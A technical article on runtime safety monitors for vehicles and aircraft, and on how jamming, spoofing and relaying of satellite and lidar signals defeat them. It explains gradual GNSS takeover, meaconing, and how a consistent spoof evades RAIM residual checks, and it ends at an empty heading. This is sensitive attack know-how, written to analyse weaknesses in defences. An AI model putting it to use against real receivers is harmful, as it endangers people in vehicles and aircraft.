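# Spoofing and jamming of the simple sensors that runtime monitors trust

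## Runtime monitors and what a false sensor reading does to them

A runtime monitor checks whether an operating machine is about to leave its safe states, and can trigger a fallback if it is. Engineers put monitors on cars, drones and aircraft whose main software they cannot fully verify. Most of that software relies on learned perception, in which neural networks trained on data turn camera images and other readings into objects and positions. The monitor uses simpler inputs, such as a position from a satellite navigation receiver, a distance from lidar (which times reflected laser pulses) or radar (which works in a similar way with radio waves), or the camera view of a printed marker of known size. The safety argument for the whole machine then depends on those inputs staying within a stated error. But an outsider who drowns out, imitates or alters the radio waves, laser light or printed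 marker may push a reading well beyond that error.

### The Simplex architecture

Most of these designs follow the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and co-workers developed for control systems in the 1990s and Sha described in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. A capable controller that is too complex to verify runs the machine in normal conditions, and a simpler controller that engineers can verify serves as a fallback. A monitor compares the machine's state with the limits of safe operation, and a switching rule transfers control to the fallback when the machine comes close to those limits.

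*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes the monitor, the rule and the fallback together as a filter. The filter takes in the machine's state and the main controller's command, then outputs the command closest to the original that keeps the machine safe. The main controller may be a neural network or a human. Auto GCAS, a filter of this kind on F-16 fighters, levelled the wings and pulled an aircraft out of a dive in May 2016 after its student pilot had passed out.

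The monitor has to switch while the machine can still avoid breaking a rule. Hobbs and colleagues separate the states that break no rule now from the smaller set of states in which the machine can still avoid breaking one later. A car two feet from a wall and heading towards it at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything, but no controller can prevent the crash. For a car that can brake at a constant rate *a* towards a wall at distance *d*, the safe states are those with *v*² ≤ 2*ad*, where *v* is the speed, and the filter has to act before the car leaves them. The car can measure its speed on board, and its makers know how hard it brakes, but it needs a sensor that measures its surroundings to get the distance, and nothing else in the rule locates the wall.

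The design appeals to certifiers because the filter has no performance goals. Verifying it gets no harder as the main controller grows, and engineers need not repeat the verification after each software update. That matters in civil aviation, where a catastrophic failure must occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours and where large neural networks are usually hard to verify rigorously. Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller, even with the filter.

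### Why the monitor gets simple sensors and classical algorithms

The filter can be relied on only if engineers can verify it, which rules out most modern perception software. *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) explains that a detector learns correlations between images and labels, so nobody can fully determine from the inputs when it will miss something. Verifying even simple properties of a neural network is NP-complete, and existing methods do not scale to networks of the size that cars use. According to *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026), the certification standards for road vehicles and for aircraft software also prohibit a safety layer from using information from an unverifiable learned component.

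Lidar combined with a geometric algorithm avoids these problems. Lidar measures distance directly, with an error that grows in proportion to distance, whereas the error of a pair of stereo cameras grows with the square of distance. The task is also simpler, because to avoid a collision a car needs to know which part of the road an obstacle occupies, not whether it is a van or a skip. Bansal and colleagues show formally that the condition for reaching a destination without hitting anything depends only on the union of all the areas that obstacles cover, so safety does not require a detector to name obstacles or tell them apart. An obstacle's height matters only if the car might pass underneath. The detector therefore has to establish only the distance to the obstacle, within a bounded error, and the line on the road that the car must not cross.

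*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reviewed four fatal crashes of vehicles under automated control, all with public investigation reports. In three, the software failed to detect a large object ahead (a truck, a crash attenuator and a white semi-trailer). In the fourth, it ignored a pedestrian whose classification kept changing. The review does not claim that these failures caused the deaths, but a monitor that checks only an object's presence and distance is meant to catch such failures.

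### A lidar detector with a proved limit

Perception Simplex, the design that came out of this work, has two layers. The mission layer drives the car with ordinary learned software, which in the tests was Baidu's open-source driving system, Apollo. The safety layer detects obstacles in the lidar data with Depth Clustering, an older geometric algorithm, and compares them with the mission layer's list. If the list lacks one of these obstacles and the car could reach it within its stopping time, the safety layer brakes. Otherwise it enforces a speed limit but leaves the mission layer in control.

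A rotating lidar carries a vertical stack of lasers at fixed angles, 64 in the paper's real-world data, so it measures a column of distances in every direction. The algorithm starts with the lowest beam, which must land on the road, and computes the slope of the line from each point to the next one up. The slope is near zero on flat road and near 90 degrees on an upright surface. Where the slope jumps by more than 10 degrees, the algorithm marks that point and every higher point in the column as part of an obstacle.

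This geometry allows a proof of when detection must happen. Two neighbouring beams on an upright obstacle always suffice, because the slope has to jump by at least 45 degrees somewhere between the road and the upper beam. One beam suffices if it strikes high enough for the slope to pass the threshold. Since the beams spread apart with distance, a low obstacle far away can fall between them. The minimum detectable height therefore rises with distance in an uneven curve, and a straight line drawn above that curve gives a bound that people can use. The algorithm detects every obstacle whose height *y*, at distance *x*, satisfies

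*y* ≥ *kx* + *b*,

where *k* and *b* depend on the lidar, its mounting and the settings of the algorithm. Bansal and colleagues extend the analysis to leaning obstacles, obstacles with a gap beneath them, sloping roads and noisy distances, provided that the noise stays within a known limit. Their example is a lidar with a stated inaccuracy of ±2 cm.

The bound on height becomes a bound on speed. Suppose that regulators fix a minimum height for obstacles that a car must detect. The line then gives the distance at which the detector is certain to find one, and the car must be able to stop within it. With *D* for that distance after deducting a margin, *a* for the braking rate and *L* for the longest computing delay, the highest safe speed is

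*v*max = √((*aL*)² + 2*aD*) − *aL*.

For the simulated car in Bansal and colleagues, with braking at 7.5 m/s², a delay of 0.01 s and obstacles 0.75 m high, the speed limit is 17.71 m/s, or about 64 km/h. This implies that *D* is only about 21 m. The simulated lidar has a range of 100 m, so the limit comes from the gaps between its beams rather than from its range.

Bansal and colleagues tested the detector on 16 clear-weather scenes from the Waymo Open Dataset, a public collection of recordings from self-driving cars. The scenes contained 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a risk of collision, and automatic scoring passed 7,402 of them. The researchers checked the other 163 by hand and attributed 153 to labels larger than the actual object and 10 to a single vehicle that the algorithm had split into pieces, which left no misses. This is a strong result, though it rests partly on their own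 judgement of the doubtful cases. The scoring also accepted distances that were too long by up to 10 cm plus 5 per cent, or about 1.3 m at 23 m, so a car that relied on such readings would need a margin to match.

In 2,400 simulated runs, Bansal and colleagues compared the complete system with a car that braked from the first instant. Starting speeds ranged from 5 to 40 m/s, and the obstacle was 10 to 100 m ahead. They deleted the obstacle from the mission layer's output, so the safety layer had to prevent the collision. Below 17.71 m/s, the safety layer avoided every collision that immediate braking avoided. However, the fault was always in the learned software, and the safety layer received correct lidar data in every run.

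### What the papers assume about the lidar data

The proofs assume the lidar data is correct, and each paper handles that assumption a little differently. *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* states the constraint that every beam that hits a solid object within range returns from the first object it hits, strongly enough for the sensor to record it. Bansal and colleagues allow two exceptions: dust, smoke, fog or rain in the air, and hostile objects with extremely reflective, absorbent or transparent surfaces. They also argue that a geometric detector offers some protection against objects shaped to fool neural networks, because it fails only in a few ways that can be stated in advance, such as missing objects below a minimum height. This is plausible for solid objects, but such a detector gives no protection against laser pulses from another source, which the paper does not discuss.

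In the later paper, Bansal and colleagues write that they consider only benign faults, "not LiDAR spoofing attacks", and acknowledge that such attacks can break the constraint on returning beams. Their method does account for bad weather. With typical values for how air absorbs laser light, haze cuts a lidar's range tenfold and dense fog a hundredfold. *D* shrinks accordingly and the speed limit falls, so the guarantee still holds, but only at very low speed. This works because a car can estimate how fog weakens the beams. An attacker has no reason to weaken all of them, or to do it evenly.

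*Synergistic Simplex* makes the broadest assumption. Under the heading "No Sensor Failure", Bansal and colleagues assume that all sensors give correct and timely measurements, with no dropouts or corrupted signals. They say that handling such failures is outside their scope and leave it to existing methods.

Synergistic Simplex lets the safety layer use some learned outputs, and it uses a graph of the dependencies between components to decide where this is harmless. Lane detection can be used because it and the learned obstacle detector do not depend on each other. A component that feeds the learned obstacle detector cannot be used, since one fault there could mislead the detector and the safety layer at the same time. The lidar is in a similar position, because in the test vehicle the learned driver takes in camera images and lidar data, and the safety layer also takes in lidar data. By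 the same reasoning, a false lidar reading can reach both layers at once, and only the assumption about sensors excludes this case from the proof.

Any proof about a physical machine starts from assumptions, and these papers state theirs openly. The proofs aren't wrong, but someone else has to secure the input, and guidance for aircraft assigns that job explicitly. *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products* (Brat and Pai, 2023), a set of recommendations from NASA, places a separate function called input assurance in front of both the monitor and the fallback. Under these recommendations, the monitor must confirm that its inputs are "valid and trusted", but manufacturers and regulators decide how.

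### The guarantee as a conditional, with an example

The guarantee is that the vehicle stops in time if the sensor never overstates the distance by more than *e*. The monitor brakes as soon as the measured distance falls to *s* + *e*, where *s* is the distance the vehicle needs to stop. The true distance is then at least *s*, so the vehicle has enough room. If the error exceeds *e*, the guarantee is still true, but it no longer applies to the vehicle because its condition is not met.

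A car travelling at 60 km/h (16.7 m/s) that reacts in 0.2 s and brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 23.2 m to stop. It covers 3.3 m before the brakes act and 19.8 m while they do. The monitor adds a margin of 0.3 m for sensor error, so it triggers braking at a measured distance of 23.5 m. The following table shows the result for various errors in the reading.

| Error in the reading | True distance when the monitor triggers braking | Result |
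|---|---|---|
| 10 m too short | 33.5 m | stops about 10 m before the obstacle |
| None | 23.5 m | stops about 0.3 m before the obstacle |
| 1 m too long | 22.5 m | hits the obstacle at about 11 km/h |
| 5 m too long | 18.5 m | hits the obstacle at about 29 km/h |
| 10 m too long | 13.5 m | hits the obstacle at about 42 km/h |
| 20 m too long | 3.5 m | hits the obstacle at almost 60 km/h |

The speed at impact is √(2*a*(δ − *m*)), where δ is the amount by which the reading is too long and *m* is the margin. This speed rises steeply at first, and an error one metre larger than the margin already produces a collision at the speed of a bicycle. It does not depend on the starting speed, so a car at 100 km/h with the same margin and the same 10 m error would also hit the obstacle at about 42 km/h, as long as its brakes act before it arrives.

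The example treats the readings as continuous, which makes the monitor look better than it would be in practice. Bansal and colleagues ran their main simulations with two lidar scans per second, and a car at 60 km/h travels 8.3 m between scans, which a real design has to allow for. The example may be too pessimistic in another respect, since the learned controller might brake on its own, perhaps because a camera clearly shows the obstacle. But the car's safety then depends on the component that the monitor was there to back up.

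Bansal and colleagues base their requirements on the difference between underestimating and overestimating a distance. A reading that is too short reduces performance, but they call one that is too long "a grave safety concern" and require a strict upper bound on that error. An engineer can establish the bound by measurement if the errors come from noise and wear, but past errors are poor evidence of how large the error could be when someone is trying to make the reading too long.

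### Jamming, spoofing, relaying and tampering

The terms for outside interference with a sensor have fairly settled meanings. Jamming drowns a signal in noise or other emissions so that the sensor gives no usable reading. Spoofing supplies a false signal that the sensor accepts as genuine. In a relay attack, called meaconing in satellite navigation, someone captures a genuine signal and retransmits it late or from another place. The content of a relayed signal is authentic, so a check on content alone will pass it. Tampering physically changes the sensor, its wiring or mounting, or the object it measures, as when someone moves a printed marker to a different wall.

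The monitor depends on signal integrity, which each of these attacks removes in a different way. A signal has integrity if it comes from its supposed source, unaltered and on time. Integrity differs from accuracy. A cheap receiver in a narrow street may be inaccurate even though every signal it picks up is genuine, and a spoofed receiver may report a very steady and precise position that is wrong.

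Random and deliberate faults call for different arguments. Engineers know roughly how often a type of sensor fails and how its errors are distributed, so they can choose *e* such that random errors rarely exceed it. They can also fit several sensors, expecting a random failure to affect only one. An attacker undermines both steps by choosing the moment, for instance when the car is closing on a stationary lorry, and the direction of the error, which will be the dangerous one. Failure statistics can't be used to estimate how often someone will attempt an attack. Adding more sensors of the same kind helps little if they all receive the same false signal, just as Bansal and colleagues note that copies of a program do not protect against a mistake they all share.

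The vocabulary of safety engineering can hide the difference. Bansal and colleagues use a standard definition of a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause of an error". That is broad enough to include a laser aimed at a lidar, but their proof covers only faults in the obstacle-detection software. Power, timing and line of sight limit how far an attacker can push a reading, and these limits vary a good deal between sensors.

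### Four ways for the monitor to go wrong

A false reading can keep the monitor from switching when it should. In Perception Simplex, an attacker could do this by making the obstacle vanish from the lidar data or appear so far away that the car seems able to stop. Either way, the safety layer detects no hazard and the mission layer stays in control. A position-based monitor fails the same way when a false satellite fix places a drone inside its permitted area after it has drifted out. The architecture exists to prevent such a missed switch, which raises no alarm. It leads to an accident only if the main controller is also about to do something dangerous. That is rare in normal driving, but an attacker who can mislead both layers through one shared sensor can cause both failures at once.

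The opposite error is a needless switch, in which a phantom obstacle or an understated distance makes the fallback take over. A car that brakes hard for no reason on a busy road endangers whoever is following it, although Bansal and colleagues are right that understated distances do not impair direct avoidance of the obstacle ahead. Correct data can also cause needless stops. In their simulations with a parked obstacle in the neighbouring lane, Perception Simplex finished the route in only one run out of ten because it kept making emergency stops. Synergistic Simplex, which uses lane detection to determine whether an obstacle is in the way, finished seven. An attacker can trigger false alarms on demand and stop a vehicle at a chosen place. Brat and Pai accept that a more safety-critical monitor may justify more false alarms, but that trade-off assumes they occur at a steady rate. Owners may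 respond to false alarms by relaxing the monitor or turning it off, which makes a missed switch more likely.

When a sensor gives no reading, the monitor's response depends on how its designers chose to interpret the missing data. Under the constraint on returning beams, a beam that does not come back indicates that nothing solid is within range, so a blinded lidar would look like an empty road unless a separate check caught it. One such check could look for columns without a ground point, since the lowest beam should always hit the ground and a column without a ground point violates the conditions of the proof. *Certification Aspects of Runtime Assurance for Urban Air Mobility*, by Torens, Nagarajan and colleagues, describes a monitor for air taxis that treats missing data as a fault. It checks the position reports that other aircraft broadcast by radio, a system called ADS-B, and raises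 a violation if no valid report has arrived for ten seconds. The paper also regards these broadcasts as open to spoofing, and the rules it implements allow automatic manoeuvres only against aircraft whose reports a second sensor has confirmed.

If a monitor treats a missing sensor reading as danger, jamming can make it switch to its fallback needlessly, but this is usually safer than continuing without the reading. How much safer depends on the machine. A car can stop without any information about its surroundings, at some risk of being hit from behind. Hobbs and colleagues point out that a fixed-wing aeroplane cannot stop in the air, so its fallback may have to fly a safe holding circle, which requires knowing its position.

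The fallback can steer by the same false reading that triggered the monitor. In the NASA scheme, both draw on the assured inputs, so if the assurance fails, it fails for both. For example, a drone might navigate well by camera and learned software while its monitor and fallback rely on satellite navigation. If an attacker spoofs the satellite position so that the drone appears to have strayed, the monitor switches to the fallback as designed, and the fallback flies the drone "back" along a course that the attacker has in effect chosen. Without the monitor, the drone would have stayed on course. A short attack may be enough in some designs, which Hobbs and colleagues call latched, because the fallback keeps control until the machine meets a set release condition.

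Brat and Pai recommend that whatever disables the main function should not also disable the monitor or the fallback. This guards against shared failures, but the drone's main function never failed. The emergency brake in Perception Simplex mostly avoids this problem because braking needs no more lidar data once it has begun, but it is a crude response. Bansal and colleagues list richer fallback actions among their main aims for future work, and Synergistic Simplex already passes obstacle locations from the safety layer to the learned planner, which can then steer around them. In separate simulations, this let the car complete 29 of 39 runs in which the planner's own perception had missed the obstacle. However, a phantom obstacle's location would be passed to the planner too, and the car might swerve to avoid it, whereas Perception Simplex would only have stopped.

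## How satellite navigation receivers are jammed and deceived

The drone in the last example flew off course because its monitor and fallback both relied on a satellite position. Global navigation satellite systems (GNSS), such as the American GPS and the European Galileo, supply that position through one-way radio broadcasts. The receiver cannot query a satellite to confirm anything, so everything it computes depends on the signals that reach its antenna.

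### From a satellite signal to a position

Each satellite carries an atomic clock and continuously transmits a code, which is a fixed sequence of ones and zeros. On the oldest civil GPS signal, the code has 1,023 elements and repeats every millisecond. The receiver generates the same code and shifts its copy in time until it lines up with the incoming signal. The shift gives the signal's arrival time, and a data message on the same signal gives the transmission time and the satellite's orbit.

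The operators publish the codes and the message format because manufacturers need them to build receivers. Anyone who wants to imitate a satellite can read the same documents. Liu and Papadimitratos (2025) write in *GNSS Spoofing Detection Based on Opportunistic Position Information* that spoofing is relatively easy because civilian signals have little or no protection. Only a few newer signals carry a digital signature.

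If the receiver had a perfect clock, the travel time multiplied by the speed of light would be the distance to the satellite. Most receivers have a cheap quartz clock, and an error of one microsecond changes every distance by 300 m. What the receiver measures is therefore a pseudorange, the distance plus the effect of the clock error:

*ρᵢ* = |*x* − *sᵢ*| + *cb* + *eᵢ*.

Here *x* is the position of the receiver, *sᵢ* the position of satellite *i*, *c* the speed of light and *b* the time by which the receiver's clock is fast. The term *eᵢ* covers the remaining errors from the atmosphere, the satellite and noise. The three coordinates of *x* and the clock error *b* are unknown, so the receiver needs at least four satellites. Under an open sky it usually has more, and it computes the position and clock error that best fit all the pseudoranges. Each fix also sets the receiver's clock, so false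 signals can make both the time and the position wrong.

Satellite navigation signals are very weak when they arrive. A GPS satellite transmits a few tens of watts from about 20,000 km up, and an antenna on the ground collects roughly 10⁻¹⁶ watts, dozens of times less than the background noise in the same band. The receiver can still find the signal by adding up thousands of code elements at the right shift, so that the signal accumulates while the noise mostly cancels out.

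### How far one jammer reaches

Jamming raises the noise until the receiver can no longer detect the signal through this summation. Received power falls with the square of distance, so a transmitter 20 km away, a thousand times closer than the satellite, can match the satellite's strength at the receiver with a millionth of its power. A jamming signal has to arrive much stronger than the satellite's, but being closer still gives the jammer an enormous advantage.

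Near the jammer, a receiver loses all satellite signals and reports no position, and its clock runs uncorrected. Farther away, it may lose only some signals or measure them less precisely, and keep reporting a position with a larger error. The jammer's operator does not need to know where any receiver is.

On 9 November 2026, about 80 aircraft over the North Sea lost GPS between 17:08 and 17:27 UTC, according to *GPS interference over the southern North Sea, 9 November 2026*, an analysis by the aviation data company HEXBIRD. A later press report, *140 fly ramt af jamming* (Martinsen, 2026), counts more than 140 aircraft, mostly over the North Sea, Germany, the Netherlands and Belgium. Another, *140 flyg tappade GPS över Nordsjön* (Wallenrud, 2026), describes an affected area 510 km in size, where aircraft at cruising height lost satellite navigation.

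HEXBIRD located the source at sea level north of the Dutch island of Texel by finding where a transmitter's lines of sight would best match which aircraft lost GPS and which kept it. Radio waves at GPS frequencies travel almost straight, so the curve of the Earth shields low aircraft unless they are close to the transmitter, while the signal can reach high aircraft from much farther away.

The same geometry determines which machines a jammer threatens. An airliner at an altitude of 11 km is above the horizon of a sea-level transmitter up to about 430 km away. The limit is about 40 km for a drone at 100 m and about 5 km for an antenna on a car roof. A transmitter on a mast, a hill or an aircraft reaches farther. A jammer on one ship can therefore disrupt aircraft over several countries without affecting most of the cars beneath them.

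Nobody has established who was responsible. *Dozens of planes lose GPS near Schiphol in jamming attack* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that six Russian-flagged ships were in the area, three of them in a convoy with a naval escort, and that the Dutch inspectorate for digital infrastructure is investigating. HEXBIRD's founder, John Wiseman, told reporters that the data can neither confirm nor rule out any particular actor (Wallenrud). *Likely Russian Naval Jamming Hits Netherlands* (RNTF, 2026), a post by a group that campaigns for backups to GPS, blames Russian naval vessels and says jamming had not reached this far west in memory.

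Seven aircraft had trouble with their navigation systems while approaching Schiphol airport, and all landed safely with directions from air traffic control. The controllers' spokesperson called jamming a "plausible" cause, according to Dagblad010's *Gps-signaal van tientallen vliegtuigen bij Schiphol verstoord* (2026). Gore-Langton reports that a KLM crew told the tower both its GPS systems had failed. Both depended on the same weak signals, so the second could not back up the first. The airliner still had trained pilots, other navigation aids and a controller on the radio, which a small drone may not have.

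Two weeks later, from 21 to 23 November, interference disrupted GPS across the northern Baltic, around Stockholm, Gotland, the Åland Islands, Helsinki and Tallinn, according to InternetUA's *У Балтійському регіоні зафіксували масштабні збої GPS* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of reports by Nordic broadcasters. The Swedish Transport Agency had no indication of a natural cause such as a solar storm and named no state. Andersen (2026) notes in *Usædvanligt syn* that GPS jamming over the Baltic has been common for years, but that it was unusual for it to hit Stockholm and its main airport, Arlanda. An analyst quoted by Katola (2026) in *GPS jamming hits northern Europe in two big November waves* attributes the Stockholm wave to a ship that had switched off its tracker. Katola also reports that interference disrupted a Finnair flight's approach to Kuopio in Finland, forcing it to climb away before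 landing from another direction.

In the North Sea case, dozens of receivers failed within the same 19 minutes, so engineers cannot treat failures in different vehicles as independent. Public records may miss such short episodes. HEXBIRD notes that GPSJAM, a website that maps interference daily, showed green for 9 November. The site marks an area red when more than a tenth of the aircraft there had trouble, so the day's undisturbed flights probably outweighed those caught in the outage.

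### Taking over a receiver

A jammed receiver at least shows that something is wrong, but a spoofed one keeps reporting a position. The attacker transmits signals with valid codes and messages, but with arrival times that fit a different place. For the attack to work, the receiver has to switch from the genuine signals to the attacker's.

Liu and Papadimitratos describe an abrupt and a gradual way to take over a receiver. In an abrupt takeover, the attacker first jams the receiver until it loses the satellites. When the receiver searches for them again, it finds the stronger false signals, and its position and time usually jump. The outage is a warning sign, but an ambiguous one, because a receiver that passes through a tunnel also loses its satellites, finds them again and corrects its position in one step.

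In a gradual takeover, the attacker first aligns the false signals with the genuine ones, so the receiver's output doesn't change. The attacker then slowly strengthens the false signals until the receiver follows them, and gradually shifts their arrival times. The reported position drifts away without a gap or jump, at a speed the vehicle could really have, and the reported time can stay almost correct. According to Liu and Papadimitratos, some trajectories of this kind are almost undetectable for a while after the attack begins, even by detectors that compare each new position with the vehicle's predicted motion. Inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation on board, offer a separate check, but their errors grow over time.

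This method is harder to carry out because the attacker has to know where the receiver is and how it is moving. The false code must overlap the genuine one, and a code element of the old civil GPS signal is about 300 m long. Liu and Papadimitratos assume that their attacker can observe the victim's position, which is realistic for a parked car or a hovering drone but less so for a car in traffic.

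Liu and Papadimitratos call relaying, or meaconing, the easiest way to obtain a spoofing signal, since the attacker does not have to generate one. The pseudorange equation shows what happens. Every signal has passed through the relay's antenna at position *r* and has picked up the same extra delay *τ* on its way to the victim, which therefore measures

*ρᵢ* = |*r* − *sᵢ*| + *c*(*b* + *τ*) + *eᵢ*.

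A receiver located at *r*, with a clock that is fast by *b* + *τ*, would make exactly the same measurements. The victim therefore computes the position of the relay's antenna, wherever the victim is, and its corrected clock ends up slow by *τ*. For a relay 3 km away, the delay is at least 10 microseconds. An ordinary quartz clock cannot reveal such a small step, although a more stable clock might. The attack is easier to detect from the position. If the relay's antenna stands still, a moving car suddenly appears parked, and every vehicle within the relay's range appears to be in the same spot.

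A more elaborate relay avoids this by delaying each satellite's signal by a different amount, which lets the attacker choose the position that the receiver computes. Liu and Papadimitratos call this selective delay. They also describe distance-decreasing attacks, in which the relay starts sending each piece of the signal before it has received the whole piece, so the signal seems to arrive earlier than it could through an ordinary relay.

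### The demonstrations of 2012 and 2013

Todd Humphreys and a group at the University of Texas at Austin showed in two early tests that takeover works on real vehicles. In June 2012, at White Sands in New Mexico, they directed false GPS signals at a small helicopter drone as it hovered. The signals indicated that the drone was rising, so its autopilot made it descend, and a safety pilot intervened before it hit the ground.

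A year later, the group used the same approach at sea, with the owner's consent, on the *White Rose of Drachs*, a 65-metre yacht in the Mediterranean. They gradually overpowered the genuine signals and shifted the reported position to one side of the planned route. The crew steered to correct the apparent error, which took the yacht off its route without triggering an alarm, while the electronic chart showed it back on course.

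Liu and Papadimitratos list the misnavigation of yachts among real-world incidents, but the 2013 case was a test under favourable conditions. The researchers transmitted from the yacht's own deck, so they did not have to follow a moving target from a distance. In the drone test, the drone hovered at a spot they knew. These tests are more than a decade old and give little indication of how hard it would be to capture a fast vehicle with a recent receiver, but they do show what happens after a capture. An autopilot and a human crew, both working properly, steered the wrong way to correct an error that did not exist. In an airliner, a false position can also reach warning systems, such as the one that alerts pilots to terrain.

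### Why the receiver's own test misses a consistent lie

Aviation receivers test their signals, usually with receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM), which engineers developed to catch a faulty satellite, such as one whose clock has drifted. Four pseudoranges always fit some position and clock error exactly, so they can't reveal a fault. With a fifth satellite, the receiver can compute a position from all five and compare each measured pseudorange with the value predicted from that position. The differences are called residuals. If they are too large, the receiver raises an alarm, and with six or more satellites it can often identify and exclude the faulty one.

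A two-dimensional example shows the strength and the limit of this test. Suppose a receiver measures its distance to three faraway beacons, one each to the east, north and west. Its clock is exact, so the only unknowns are how far east and how far north it is, and it has one more measurement than it needs to find them. If the receiver moves 1 m east, its distance to the eastern beacon shrinks by 1 m, its distance to the western beacon grows by 1 m, and its distance to the northern beacon stays the same.

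If a fault makes the eastern range 100 m too long, that range alone would place the receiver 100 m west of its true position, while the correct western range supports the true position. The best fit, which minimizes the sum of the squared residuals, lies halfway between, so the computed position is 50 m wrong. The eastern and western residuals are 50 m each, which would trigger an alarm at any reasonable threshold.

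An attacker who controls all three signals can instead choose a false point, for example 60 m east and 80 m north of the receiver. The attacker shortens the eastern range by 60 m and the northern range by 80 m, and lengthens the western range by 60 m. All three ranges then match the false point, so the computed position is 100 m wrong and every residual is zero.

| What is wrong with the ranges | Position error | Residuals (east, north, west) |
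|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 m | 0, 0, 0 m |
| East 100 m too long | 50 m | 50, 0, 50 m |
| North 100 m too long | 100 m | 0, 0, 0 m |
| East 60 m too short, north 80 m too short, west 60 m too long | 100 m | 0, 0, 0 m |

The third case in the table has no attacker, but a single fault in the northern range still goes unnoticed because no other beacon measures the north–south direction. A receiver therefore has to calculate how much error could go undetected with its current satellites. It expresses the result as a protection level, which is a bound on the position error that holds with a stated probability under an assumed set of faults.

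In the example, adding a fourth beacon to the south makes the calculation possible. If any one range is now wrong by *f*, the position is wrong by *f*/2, and two residuals are *f*/2 each. The square root of the sum of their squares is *f*/√2. If the receiver raises an alarm when this value exceeds 30 m, the largest fault that can go undetected is about 42 m, which moves the position by about 21 m. This position error is the protection level, before the allowance for noise that a real receiver would add.

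The attacker can also make the fourth range 80 m too long. The residuals are still zero and the protection level is still 21 m, but the position is wrong by 100 m. The calculation is correct, but it assumes that at most one range is faulty, and here four are. Newer forms of RAIM allow for several faults at once, or for the failure of a whole satellite system, but they weight these cases by how often satellites fail without an attack.

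An attacker can shift the computed position without changing the residuals, however many satellites the receiver uses. Near a given position, the changes in the pseudoranges can be written as *y* = *Hz*, where *z* contains the changes in position and clock error, and the matrix *H* contains the directions to the satellites. The receiver computes the best-fitting *z* and tests the residuals *y* − *Hz*. To shift the solution by *d*, an attacker adds *Hd* to the measurements. The best fit then moves by exactly *d*, so the residuals do not change.

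RAIM can still expose a careless attack. If the receiver picks up both genuine and false signals, perhaps because the attacker imitates GPS but not Galileo, the two groups disagree and the residuals grow. But if the false signals outnumber the genuine ones and agree with one another, a receiver that excludes outliers may discard the genuine signals.

### VAIPOSA, a safety cage that relies on protection levels

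The VAIPOSA project, funded by the European Space Agency, based a runtime monitor for self-driving cars on a protection level. In *A Safety Cage for Reliable GNSS and AI-based PNT*, Gomez, Griggio and colleagues describe a car with two sources of position. A conventional satellite receiver computes an absolute position about once a second. A visual system with two cameras uses neural networks to find and match features from image to image, and computes how the car has moved. The monitor, or safety cage, gives each source a weight between 0 and 1. A Kalman filter, a standard method for merging uncertain measurements over time, combines the two.

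The safety cage judges the satellite position by its horizontal protection level, the radius of a circle around the computed position that should contain the true one, with an accepted risk of two in a billion that it does not. The radius has to stay below a threshold based on the road's width. If it does not do so over three seconds, the safety cage raises an alarm and blocks the satellite position. Below the threshold, the weight given to the satellite position depends on how the current radius compares with its average over the last 20 steps. The weight falls to one half when the radius reaches one and a half times that average, and almost to zero at a little over twice the average. Gomez and colleagues found that the protection level starts out too pessimistic, so they looked at its trend until it settled.

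Gomez and colleagues tested the system in 360 simulated drives, each with one fault in either the satellite receiver or the cameras, and computed the root-mean-square position error for each drive. The median error was 4.9 m with the safety cage, 20.1 m with satellites alone and 16.2 m with cameras alone. A filter with fixed weights had a similar median of 6.1 m, but its mean was 23.4 m, compared with 8.5 m for the safety cage, so the safety cage helped most in the worst drives. These are clear gains, but an error of 4.9 m is still wider than a traffic lane, and the team acknowledges that it has tested only in simulation, with a limited set of faults.

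According to the paper, its simplified model represents faults from spoofing, jamming and reflected signals. In the experiments, however, a satellite fault only removes satellites. The simulator limits which satellite systems are available, caps the number of visible satellites and randomly picks which ones to keep. The remaining signals are genuine, so the tests cover partial or complete loss of signal, as in a tunnel or near a jammer, but no drive included a false position. The paper's fault analysis for the satellite receiver lists unintentional radio interference, antenna faults and problems with the satellites, but not deliberate deception.

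The published rules suggest that the safety cage could accept a spoofed position. An attacker can imitate many strong, well-spread satellites whose ranges agree, which would keep the protection level small and steady. The false position would then pass the threshold and keep a weight close to 1. None of Gomez and colleagues' weighting rules compares the satellite position with the motion the cameras measure. They mention checking that the position lies on a road, but a false position that drifts along the road would pass that check.

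The Kalman filter would still use the visual measurements. But the cameras measure only changes in position, and their errors add up, so the filter uses the satellite position to correct them. Even if the cameras measured the car's motion correctly during a slow takeover, the filter would keep shifting its position estimate towards the false position.

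## Ground proximity warnings fed with false satellite positions

VAIPOSA's safety cage has been tested against faults only in simulation, but airliners carry an older monitor that also depends on satellite positions. The terrain awareness and warning system (TAWS) warns the pilots to pull up when the aircraft is about to fly into the ground. Airlines have used such systems for decades, and accidents of this kind have become very rare. Since late 2023, many aircraft flying near conflict zones have received spoofed signals, so there is now a large record of how a certified monitor behaves when the sensor it relies on is wrong.

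### One warning system, two kinds of sensor

The system's oldest functions use a radio altimeter, which measures height by timing the echo of radio waves off the ground. According to OPSGROUP's *Report of the 2024 GPS Spoofing Workgroup* (2024), they combine this height and its rate of change with the flap and landing gear settings and the runway's landing beam. Spoofing does not affect these functions because they do not use satellite positions.

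Their weakness is that the altimeter measures only downwards. If an aircraft flies level at 130 m/s, 500 m above a valley floor, towards a mountainside that rises at 30 degrees, the ground below it starts to rise only about 870 m before impact, which leaves less than seven seconds. In front of a vertical cliff, the altimeter would give no warning.

The look-ahead functions, usually called enhanced GPWS, are meant to close this gap. They compare the aircraft's position and altitude with a stored map of terrain, obstacles and runways. In simplified form, the system raises an alert if, for some point *p* on the path ahead,

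*z* − *T*(*p*) < *c*,

where *z* is the aircraft's altitude, *T*(*p*) the stored height of the terrain at *p*, and *c* the clearance that the designers require. The map can show a mountainside long before the ground below the aircraft begins to rise. However, the system has to know where the aircraft is to look up the right part of the map, and it has to know *z* to compare the heights.

Both values depend on satellite navigation. If the satellite position drops out, the system can take its horizontal position from the inertial sensors, although some newer inertial units also use satellite data. According to OPSGROUP, the look-ahead functions still rely on satellites for altitude. Jamming therefore tends to disable these functions and leave the crew with the basic ones, which give less time to react. If the signals are spoofed instead, the look-ahead functions keep running on false data.

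### False alerts and missing alerts

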